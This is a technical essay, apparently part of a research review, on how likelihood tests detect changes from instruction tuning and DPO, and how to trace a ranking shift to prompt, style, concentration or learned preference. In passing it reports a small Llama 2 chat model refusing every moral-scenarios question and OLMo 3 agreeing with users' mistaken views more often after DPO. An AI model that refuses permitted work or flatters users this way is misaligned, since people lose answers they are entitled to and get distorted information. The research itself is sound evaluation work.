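The position counts as unshifted because A is first in both models. But 58% of the probability has moved, the log-odds of A over B have risen from 0.13 to 6.89 nats, and C has overtaken B. Qwen3 8B is a real example of this pattern. Both versions give 17 the highest probability, but the base model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among about 15 equally likely integers, while the tuned model's equals that of a choice among about 1.2.

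Differences at a small share of positions can also add up to a large difference between whole responses. The KL divergence between two models over complete responses is the sum of the average divergences at each position. If 40 positions in a thousand-token response contribute 0.5 nats each and the rest contribute nothing, the total is 20 nats. The tuned model then gives its own responses a log-probability that is, on average, 20 nats higher than the base model gives them, even though the two models' predictions are identical at 96% of positions.

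The choice of text matters as much as the choice of measure. Lin, Zhang, Meng and their colleagues all scored text written by the trained model, so their averages leave out responses that only the base model would write. Suppose a base model begins 55% of its responses with "I" and 45% with "The", and tuning raises "The" to 99.9% and lowers "I" to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, a typical 100-token response from the tuned model has one marginal position and 99 unshifted ones. But every response that begins with "I" is now 550 times less probable, and those responses made up 55% of the base model's output.

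The KL divergence also depends on which model wrote the text. In this example, it is 0.79 nats when averaged over the tuned model's responses and 3.11 nats when averaged over the base model's. An evaluator can detect the loss by sampling responses from both models and scoring each set under both.

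## When a likelihood test detects tuning and when it does not

A likelihood test scores the same answers in a base model and its tuned version. It should detect tuning more readily than a comparison of their written answers, and some likelihood tests detect changes too small to alter any written answer. Others give almost the same result for base and tuned models whose written answers differ greatly. The outcome depends on which text the evaluator scores, what comes before that text, and whether the evaluator reports log-probabilities or only counts right answers.

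### Why likelihood should be a sensitive measure

One of the argument's four premises is that training acts directly on log-likelihoods. Instruction tuning raises the log-likelihood of demonstrated responses, and the DPO loss depends on the log-odds between two responses. A model writes something different only because its probabilities have changed. But training acts directly only on the likelihoods of the training responses given their prompts. The likelihood of other text changes only as far as the training generalises to it, and the likelihood of a sentence with no question before it may change very little.

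Log-likelihood is also continuous, and almost any change to a model's parameters shifts it slightly. If the model always picks the most probable token, its written answer stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable at some step.

Scoring can also detect changes in answers that are too rare to sample, as long as the evaluator thinks to list them. Suppose tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. Scoring the answer once under each model shows that its log-likelihood rose by 2.30 nats. If the evaluator samples 100 responses from each model instead, the chance of never seeing the answer is 99% before tuning and 90% after. With 10,000 samples from each model, the answer would appear about once before tuning and about ten times after. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same limit on sampling for an event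 tested on random prompts. If the event's probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The last premise is that a computed likelihood has no sampling noise. This is nearly true on a machine the evaluator controls, but less true of commercial services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the log-probability of each possible next token fluctuated around an average. Other users' requests in the same batch and differences between machines can both cause this. Averaging repeated requests reduces the noise. Even exact scores leave the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible questions.

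### Style in long answers

Sensitivity is not always useful, because much of what changes may be style. Take a 200-token answer in which tuning makes 12 tokens more probable, such as a polite opening and some list formatting, by 3 nats each. The answer's log-likelihood rises by 36 nats, which makes it about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as probable, with no change of content. (These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement.)

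If a rival answer contains the same 12 tokens in the same places, the 36 nats cancel and the log-odds between the two answers don't change. If the rival is written in another style, the log-odds shift by the full 36 nats. A shift of 3 nats at the one word that makes an answer right or wrong would then be hard to detect. Dividing by length turns the 36 nats into 0.18 nats per token, which looks small but has the same cause.

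### What is lost when accuracy replaces the score

Many studies convert likelihoods into accuracy, the share of questions on which the right answer scores highest. Accuracy is less sensitive than the likelihoods because a question's result changes only when the right answer gains or loses the top score. Suppose a question has two listed answers and the right one's share of their combined probability rises from 0.495 to 0.505. The log-odds rise by 0.04 nats, and the question goes from wrong to right. If the share instead rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the log-odds rise by 4.56 nats and the accuracy stays the same.

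Tuning often produces the second kind of change because it tends to concentrate probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for example, the total variation distance between OLMo 2's answers and a requested distribution grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy also stays the same when reversals cancel each other out.

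### Detecting a single training step

The strongest support for the sensitivity argument comes from a test that does not depend on content. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small tuned models by training them further, adding random noise to their parameters or deleting some parameters. The least training any version received was a single step on one conversation. To compare two models, they sent each the letter "x" ten times, averaged the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, and measured how far apart the averages were. They compared this method with two tests based on generated text.

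| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of sampled texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The confidence intervals of the top two tests overlap, but the log-probability test was better at finding small changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted parameters, it reliably detected the deletion of as few as one in 1,024, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and one in two for the sampled texts. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of parameters, was hard for every method to detect.

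A difference in likelihood after the letter "x" shows that someone has altered the model, but it doesn't show which answers have gained or lost. It therefore supports the claim that the test can detect tuning, but not the stronger claim that it can measure changes in ranking.

Log-likelihood has also detected tuning in a test with meaningful answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and computed the likelihood of each person's responses under models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model gave those responses a higher likelihood than its tuned version did in almost every direct comparison. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

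Concentration could explain part of this, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one response assigns a low likelihood to any other response people chose. But concentrating probability on the base model's first choice would not change how often the model's first choice matched people's responses. Binz and colleagues found that this rate did change, so tuning must also have changed which response ranked first.

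### Ranking declarative statements

The largest test of the argument found evidence against it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 45 base models and 50 tuned ones, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They used another language model to turn every option into a statement. For instance, a question about what clouds form became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by each option in turn. The models scored each statement without the question, the other options or a chat template. A model got a question right if it gave the true statement the lowest perplexity, which means the highest average log-probability per token.

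Accuracy on these statements rose slowly with model size, following roughly the same curve for base and tuned models. When the researchers instead asked the same models to write the letter of the right option, small models often did worse than they had on the statements, while large ones did far better. Tuned models began to do better with letters than with statements at a much smaller size than base models did.

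Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer, and changes the underlying probabilities much less. Their results fit this view but don't establish it, because the test would miss several kinds of change. All the statements for one question share most of their wording, so a change of style raises or lowers their probabilities together without changing their order. The study also reports accuracy but not how many statements changed rank or how far their log-odds moved.

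In most models, the two best statements had almost the same perplexity. Tuning should easily reverse the order of statements that close, so the stable accuracy suggests either that tuning changed their perplexities by similar amounts or that the reversals cancelled out. However, a small gap in perplexity can mean a large difference in probability. If two 15-token statements have perplexities of 20 and 21, the first is about twice as probable as the second.

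A control experiment helps to show why the statements were insensitive. For 51 of the models, the researchers scored each option by likelihood after a prompt that contained the question and all the options. Accuracy then rose with model size about as steeply as it did for written answers, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.54. All models in the control had the same plain prompt, so neither likelihood scoring nor the missing chat template explains the flat results. The statements, unlike the control prompts, had no question to answer and no list to choose from. The control is weaker evidence about the effect of tuning, because the statistical comparison concerned growth with model size.

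Some agreement between option scores and written answers is also true by definition. If the model writes the most probable token and that token is one of the option letters, that letter also has the highest score.

### Plausible and grammatical sentences

Earlier work on sentence pairs found the same stability. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair contained a plausible sentence and a less plausible one, and a model was correct if it gave the plausible one the higher log-likelihood. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

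| Example pair | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 0.82 → 0.73* | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94* | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 0.91 → 0.93* | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Six of the nine differences are not significant, and two of the other three are losses. The biggest change was Mistral's nine-point drop on pairs in which two people swap roles. Much of the tuned models' weakness on these pairs came from sentences in the active voice, so grammatical form may have affected the scores as well as plausibility.

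Kauf and colleagues also put both sentences into a prompt and asked which was more plausible, 1 or 2. On the pairs with two people, Mistral's accuracy with this prompt rose from 0.63 to 0.84 after tuning, while its accuracy from sentence likelihoods fell. Both tests used likelihoods to measure the same knowledge, since Kauf and colleagues read the prompted answer by comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2". The results moved in opposite directions because one test scored the sentences and the other scored an answer about them. The prompt was not a reliable alternative, however, because Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with every wording.

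Comparing the likelihoods of two matched sentences can cancel most of a shift that affects both. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, using common words in one set and rarer words in two others. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log-likelihood. Among base models, the average log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 between the most common and the rarest words, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the benchmark's common-word and rarest-word sets. Tuning could likewise change every sentence's likelihood greatly without changing the result of a matched-pair test.

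### Beliefs and biases

Single-word likelihoods, like sentence likelihoods, can fail to register tuning. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 passages. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the test compares the log-probabilities of "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David sees the wine being moved, so "fridge" is right.

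Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but tuning did not significantly predict it. The best models, which included both base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached about 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. To check whether the format was unfair to tuned models, Trott and colleagues rewrote the passages as questions inside a chat template. The average for 21 tuned models rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

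The format therefore explains little of the null result. However, that result concerns accuracy across a varied collection of models. The regression doesn't measure how far the log-odds moved between each base model and its tuned version, and those shifts could be large without correcting many answers.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, compared generated and likelihood-scored answers in a test for social bias. They told the tuned Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and gave it exam questions from MMLU. Accuracy varied less when they chose the letter with the highest likelihood than when the model generated one, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020. Differences between the personas were also smaller with likelihood scoring.

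This supports the premise that likelihood is less noisy, but it doesn't show that likelihood detects bias better, because a smaller difference could mean either less noise or a weaker response to the persona. The comparison also used one small tuned model and no base model, so it cannot show whether tuning changed the bias.

The choice of question affected the results much more than the scoring method did. With four other models, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas on the exam were significant, even before correction for the number of tests. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked those models what salary to request in a job interview, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. An evaluator who used only the exam could have concluded that the models treated all the personas alike, whichever scoring method they used.

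### When the scored answer is not the written one

A likelihood test can also show a change that users would never notice, or miss one that they would. Both errors can happen when the evaluator scores the first token of the assistant's turn but the tuned model begins with something other than its answer. Wang and colleagues (2024) found fewer mismatches between first-token scores and written answers in larger Llama 2 chat models. On survey questions, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% with 7 billion parameters to 13.3% with 70 billion.

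Likelihood scores can be misleading when a model refuses to answer. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, but first-token scoring still selected a letter for each question. Comparing those letters with the base model's would have missed the most obvious effect of tuning, which was that the model no longer answered.

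First-token scores are also less stable than written answers. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each survey question ten times, the written answers were more consistent than the first-token choices in five of six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same advantage under a wider range of changes to the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust only in a version of Mistral, the one model whose first token matched its written answer.

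Even a valid letter at the start can be misleading. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a choice of option A. Prefilling prevents this error, and it greatly improved accuracy in some of their exam tests. It was less effective in *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which used ten tuned models to simulate people's answers to political surveys. The researchers changed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured how often a model's answers agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored as follows.

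| How the researchers read the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Output restricted to a valid option in a fixed data format | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.76 |

The restricted output resembles a likelihood test because, when the model always takes the most probable token, this method also picks the most probable valid continuation after a fixed opening. The large gap between 0.32 and 0.74 therefore cannot come only from using probabilities instead of text. The instructions and the words just before the answer must matter too, though Ahnert and colleagues didn't test these separately.

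The problem persists in newer models when the prompt is complicated. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a prompt quoting a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and permitted only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question. In one case, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted numbers had a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹².

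Scoring still produced a forecast, because dividing by even a tiny total gives shares that add up to one. The forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader got right from those it got wrong (AUC 0.493). When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615. Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped the Qwen3 models from starting with a letter.

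A low total probability is a warning, but the ranking can still be useful. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True". On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each Qwen3 model, because the models were about to write a letter instead. The library's score was no better than chance, but comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUC of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on a set of trivia questions. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking any such score against the outcome it should predict.

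Likelihood and generation tests can also give different results for base models, so tuning does not explain every mismatch between them. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) found that on MMLU, the OLMo 2 7B base model slightly outperformed the Qwen2.5 3B base model when scored by likelihood, but Qwen did better when both models generated their reasoning and answers. A gap between scored and written answers is evidence about tuning only if it is larger, or of a different kind, in the tuned model than in its base model.

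### Which format detects which change

The table assumes that an evaluator runs the same test on both models and starts scoring where each model would give its answer.

| Test format | Listed answers change order | Gap widens, order stays | Style or opening changes | Rare listed answer gains | Unlisted answer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods of full answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mixed with content | Yes | No |
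| Accuracy from full-answer likelihoods | Only if the right answer gains or loses first place | No | Only if it moves the right answer into or out of first place | Rarely | No |
| Accuracy on bare declarative statements | Only if the true statement gains or loses first place | No | Rarely, because the statements share a style | Rarely | No |
| Log-odds between option letters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
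| Total probability of the listed answers | No | No | Often | Barely | Yes, if the total falls, but not which answer gained |
| One written answer, most probable token each time | Only if the written answer changes | No | Yes | No | Only if the model now writes it |
| 100 sampled answers | Yes, among common answers | Yes, if the change is large | Yes | No | Yes, if it becomes common |

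## Tracing a change in ranking to its cause

When a tuned model ranks answers differently from its base model, the cause may be the prompt, the wording of the answers or the weights. An evaluator can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time, because each cause would produce a different result.

| Possible cause | What the evaluator should find |
|---|---|
| Prompt format | The difference shrinks when both models get the same prompt |
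| Answer style | The difference shrinks when the competing answers share a style |
| Lost knowledge | The right answer falls under every prompt, wording and test format |
| Concentration | Gaps between answers grow, but their order stays the same |
| Learned preference | The shift survives all these controls and appears when preference training begins |

Several causes can act at once, so the aim is usually to estimate how much each contributed to a shift. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The first two need only more scoring runs, while the later ones need extra checkpoints, altered weights or large samples of text.

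### The same prompt for both models

The easiest control is to give the tuned model the same plain completion prompt as the base model. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, did this for questions with numerical answers, such as the area of a lake. They queried each model family in three ways and later ran their complete question-answering system with each set of weights.

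| Family | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat prompt | Tuned, completion prompt | Loss in the complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.085 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.016 |

The first three columns cover 100 questions about areas. They give the share of questions for which the model's most frequent answer, out of 8 to 12 samples, was within 5% of the true value. Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings of each question and reported the results for the best one. They chose it on the same 100 questions, so the figures are slightly too high. The last column covers six kinds of fact and shows how much the score fell when they swapped the base weights for the tuned ones.

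The base version did at least as well as the tuned version in all four families, on both areas and venue seating capacity. The prompt explains almost none of the difference in gemma-3-27b, where the tuned model scored 0.59 with one prompt and 0.58 with the other. In Mistral Nemo, the completion prompt recovered three of the eight lost points. The evidence that instruction tuning lowers scores in general is much weaker than the Gemma 3 results suggest. Mistral Nemo's eight-point gap on 100 questions could easily be partly chance, and gemma-2-27b lost nothing in the complete system.

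Testing the tuned model with both prompts, as Khalil and Mourad did, also guards against penalising it for an unfamiliar format. Another mistake is to attribute an effect to the weights when a prompt can produce it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that prompting alone can make base models give the narrow range of answers typical of tuned ones.

Researchers can also separate the effect of a prompt's phrasing from that of the chat template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned version that keeps its chat template. Both models get the base prompt's phrasing, so phrasing cannot explain the differences between them.

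### Did the tuned model forget?

Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned gemma-3-27b forgot facts it had learned. Their evidence is the share of questions for which the right answer appeared in at least one sample, which fell from 0.95 to 0.69. (The paper's table attributes the lower figure to the chat prompt, and its text to the completion prompt.)

Twelve samples are too few to show that the model has forgotten a fact. An answer with a probability of 0.02 would appear in 12 samples only 22% of the time, yet it could still be the model's second choice among thousands of possible numbers. To test the claim, an evaluator would need to compute the probability of the right number under both models. Elsewhere in the paper, Khalil and Mourad write only that the facts become extremely rare in the tuned model's output, and their data support this.

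Concentration alone doesn't explain the result either. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the most frequent answer would have stayed the same. Instead, the right answer lost first place on a net of about 30 of the 100 questions, so the ranking changed.

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for forgetting more directly. They fine-tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. But fine-tuning barely changed the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of a subset of the TriviaQA questions. The first token of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking, although a wrong answer can begin with the same token.

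They then examined 300 questions that only the base model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of these, the tuned model's answer had the wrong format or too much text, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90%. Most of the apparent loss was therefore a change in how the model answered. This probably doesn't fully explain the Gemma 3 results, because Khalil and Mourad's complete system already includes worked examples and the tuned models still did worse with it.

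*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures forgetting and gains separately instead of reporting only the net change. For the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, forgetting on knowledge questions was 15.0% and gains were 7.5%.

### The same answers in several styles

To test whether style caused the change, an evaluator writes each answer in several ways, for example as a bare phrase, a full sentence and a polite assistant's reply. Both models then score every version. If the log-odds between answers in different styles differ from one model to the other, but the log-odds between answers in the same style do not, style is the cause.

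Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, showed how large the effect of wording can be. They trained one small model on English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. The two models saw nearly the same information in different words, but they scored 44.5% and 40.1% on HellaSwag. When the researchers rephrased every option and scored it by its most probable wording, the scores became 41.5% and 42.7%, which put the second model slightly ahead. On ARC-Easy, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1.

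An evaluator must rephrase all the options, because rephrasing only some of them can change the measured accuracy. When Janeiro and colleagues rephrased only the right answers on ARC-Easy, the accuracy of their smallest English model rose by about 8 points, and when they rephrased only the wrong ones it fell by about 12. Using each option's highest-scoring wording is suitable for testing whether a model has learned a fact. Summing the probabilities of an answer's wordings is better for estimating how often the model would give that answer.

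A language model asked to make a reply more polite may also correct its spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, account for such side effects by rewriting twice. They compare the first rewrite with a second that restores the original level of politeness, so both texts have the corrected spelling. They designed the method for reward models, but it should also work for changes in log-likelihood under the same assumptions. One assumption is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It would fail if making a reply more polite always added a safety warning and making it less polite always removed the warning.

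### One training stage at a time

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, which lets an evaluator see when a ranking changed. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, used such checkpoints to see when brand recommendations changed. In 26 of 42 categories, the brand that the 102 models named most often differed from the one they would pick. For running shoes, for instance, they usually named Nike, but they picked Brooks.

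Parikh gave every checkpoint from three open model families a list containing both brands and a third, began the reply with "I'd pick", and compared the two brands' probabilities. He averaged over two list orders because base models favour the first item. The table shows the probability of the commonly picked brand relative to the commonly named one.

| Family | Base | After instruction tuning | Change during DPO, in points (90% interval) |
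|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

The preference changed little during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. The DPO comparison is cleaner than the one before it, which also involved a change of prompt, because the base models had a completion prompt and all later checkpoints had a chat prompt.

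Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs for recommendations of the commonly picked brand and found only four, three in preferred responses and one in a rejected response. He suspects that the models instead learned general preferences from the models that judged the training responses. GPT-4o rated the Tulu data, and DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards brands that the current GPT-4o recommends. The interval runs from 2 to 14 points, so this evidence is only suggestive, and it covers one model family.

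Parikh also checked whether DPO had merely concentrated probability on answers that were already likely. If concentration works like a lower sampling temperature, it multiplies every log-odds by the same factor, so gaps widen but no pair changes order. The squeezing effect could also favour the base model's second choice, but the commonly picked brand was the second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories, and DPO didn't favour second choices over that brand.

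Parikh's one-word census is an example of concentration instead. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories both before and after instruction tuning, but that answer's share of the leading candidates' probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Much of instruction tuning's effect on what the models wrote therefore came from concentration and from learning to answer at all.

When a model changes during one training stage, the training method isn't necessarily the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same types of training with different data. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning by the end of instruction tuning and another 4% during DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% and then another 23%. Switching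 off the written reasoning did not restore the diversity, so the output format wasn't responsible.

Differences in default settings can also be mistaken for effects of training. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports that the most common answer's share rose by 6 points between the instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think. But the two checkpoints have different default system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). When both checkpoints had the same system prompt, the tests no longer supported the conclusion that the share had changed.

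Retraining a model on separate parts of the data gives stronger evidence about which part caused a change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO as before it. The researchers then trained the pre-DPO checkpoint on separate parts of the DPO data. The pairs that contrast a large model's response with a small model's raised the rate of agreement more than the pairs judged by GPT did.

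### Subtracting the reference model's score

Subtracting one checkpoint's log-likelihood from another's cancels any fixed penalty for length or rare wording, and it requires no further model runs once the scores exist. Subtracting the base model's score gives the effect of all the tuning, while subtracting the instruction-tuned model's score gives only the effect of later training.

This difference multiplied by beta is called the implicit reward, but the name doesn't mean that the model learned a preference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out that, under mild conditions, any model can be described as a reward-trained version of any other. They computed the difference between Llama and Gemma, neither of which started from the other, and found that it favoured "Freedom" over "Love" as the greatest thing ever.

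Raw differences also give too much prominence to text that neither model would write. Christian and colleagues therefore weight each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted difference = ½ × (P_reference + P_tuned) × log (P_tuned ÷ P_reference)

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, "Bananas are yellow." has the largest raw change, at −5.19 nats, but a weighted change of only −0.00001. "Canberra." has a raw change of 0.80 nats and the largest weighted change, at 0.46. The weighting works for single tokens and short answers, but for long responses both probabilities are so small that nearly every weighted difference would be close to zero.

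### Scaling the weight change

An evaluator with access to the weights can apply the tuning update in part, or in excess:

scaled weights = base weights + scale × (tuned weights − base weights)

A scale of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses this method to find out why tuned models are poor at producing answers in requested proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The researchers collected 200 answers for each of five target distributions at every scale, always with the same prompt of three worked examples. The distances are total variation distances from the target.

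| Scale | Qwen2.5 7B, distance | Qwen2.5 7B, probability of the top answer | OLMo 2 7B, distance | OLMo 2 7B, probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.588 | 0.236 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.635 | 0.254 | 0.431 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.849 | 0.317 | 0.477 |
| 1.25 | 0.519 | 0.947 | 0.410 | 0.550 |

The OLMo update covers only instruction tuning. The prompt never changed, so the increases must come from the change in weights. The probability of the top answer rose, so the increases are at least partly due to probability becoming more concentrated.

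The prompt also affects the distance in Qwen. The tuned model's distance was 0.459 with the worked examples and 0.540 with its chat template, so about three-quarters of the full increase from 0.198 came from the weights. For OLMo, the two prompts gave almost the same result. More training doesn't necessarily increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further pretrained from the same base on a very large amount of mostly non-instruction text, had a distance of 0.168.

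Scaling the full update cannot separate style from preference, because the update contains both. An evaluator could instead scale only the difference between the instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints. The intermediate models also need testing on ordinary tasks, because an odd ranking at a scale of 0.5 may come from a damaged model. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) finds that models partway between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder performed worse than either. *OPDArena* (2026) reports that scaling beyond 1 often lowered accuracy on the trained task, and that at those scales updates from supervised training caused more forgetting than updates from reinforcement learning.

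### Checking against sampled text

Sampling takes a lot of work because someone must generate and classify many responses, but it shows whether users would notice the change. In Parikh's brand study, sampled choices agreed with log-probabilities to within a few points in most cases. The exception was OLMo 3 7B. On lists that its own instruction-tuned checkpoint had written, the preferred brand's share by log-probability rose from 37% to 51% during DPO and then stayed level. Its share of sampled choices rose only from 34% to 36% during DPO, then to 42% during reinforcement learning. The change therefore occurs during DPO when measured by log-probability, but mostly during reinforcement learning when measured by sampling. Parikh's conclusion about DPO is better supported for the other two families, where both methods show the rise at that stage.

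### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A user writes that their knee has hurt for a month and asks what to do. The evaluator compares a polite reply that recommends seeing a doctor with the terse reply "Just rest it." The base model with a plain prompt favours the terse reply by 4 nats, and the tuned model with its chat template favours the polite one by 5, so the log-odds have shifted by 9 nats towards the polite reply.

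The evaluator first runs both models with both prompts. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses a similar grid to separate the effect of a hint in the prompt from the effect of training. The figures here are the log-odds of the doctor reply over the rest reply.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −4.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Tuned | +2.5 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
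| Effect of the weights | +6.5 | +7.5 | |

The template's effect depends on the model, so there is no unique way to divide the 9 nats between the template and the weights. Averaging the two rows assigns 2 nats to the template and 7 to the weights.

Next, the evaluator writes both pieces of advice in both styles. This table shows how much the new weights change each reply's log-likelihood, averaged over the two prompts.

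| Advice | Polite reply | Terse reply | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | +3.0 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Rest | +1.5 | −4.0 | +5.5 |
| Effect of the advice | +1.5 | +2.5 | |

The original pair accounts for 3.0 − (−4.0), or 7 nats. On average, 5 of these come from style and 2 from the advice. The full shift of 9 nats is therefore 2 from the template, 5 from style and 2 from a remaining preference for seeing a doctor.

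Suppose that when the two replies share a style, the base model already favours the doctor by 1 nat and the tuned model by 3. Then the template and the style caused the original reversal, while tuning strengthened the base model's existing preference between the two pieces of advice.

Some of that growth could come from concentration. If tuning multiplies the gaps between unrelated pairs of answers by 1.4 on average, it would widen a gap of 1 nat to 1.4, which would explain 0.4 of the remaining 2 nats and leave 1.6 for a learned preference. If the gap is 1.5 nats after instruction tuning and 2.9 after DPO, most of the change happened during DPO.

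Finally, the evaluator samples several hundred responses from each model and sorts them by advice, ignoring style. If these were the only two pieces of advice, gaps of 1 and 3 nats would mean that 73% of the base model's responses and 95% of the tuned model's recommend a doctor. If the sampled shares barely differ between the models, the scored replies don't represent what the models usually write, and the evaluator needs to repeat the scoring with replies from the samples.
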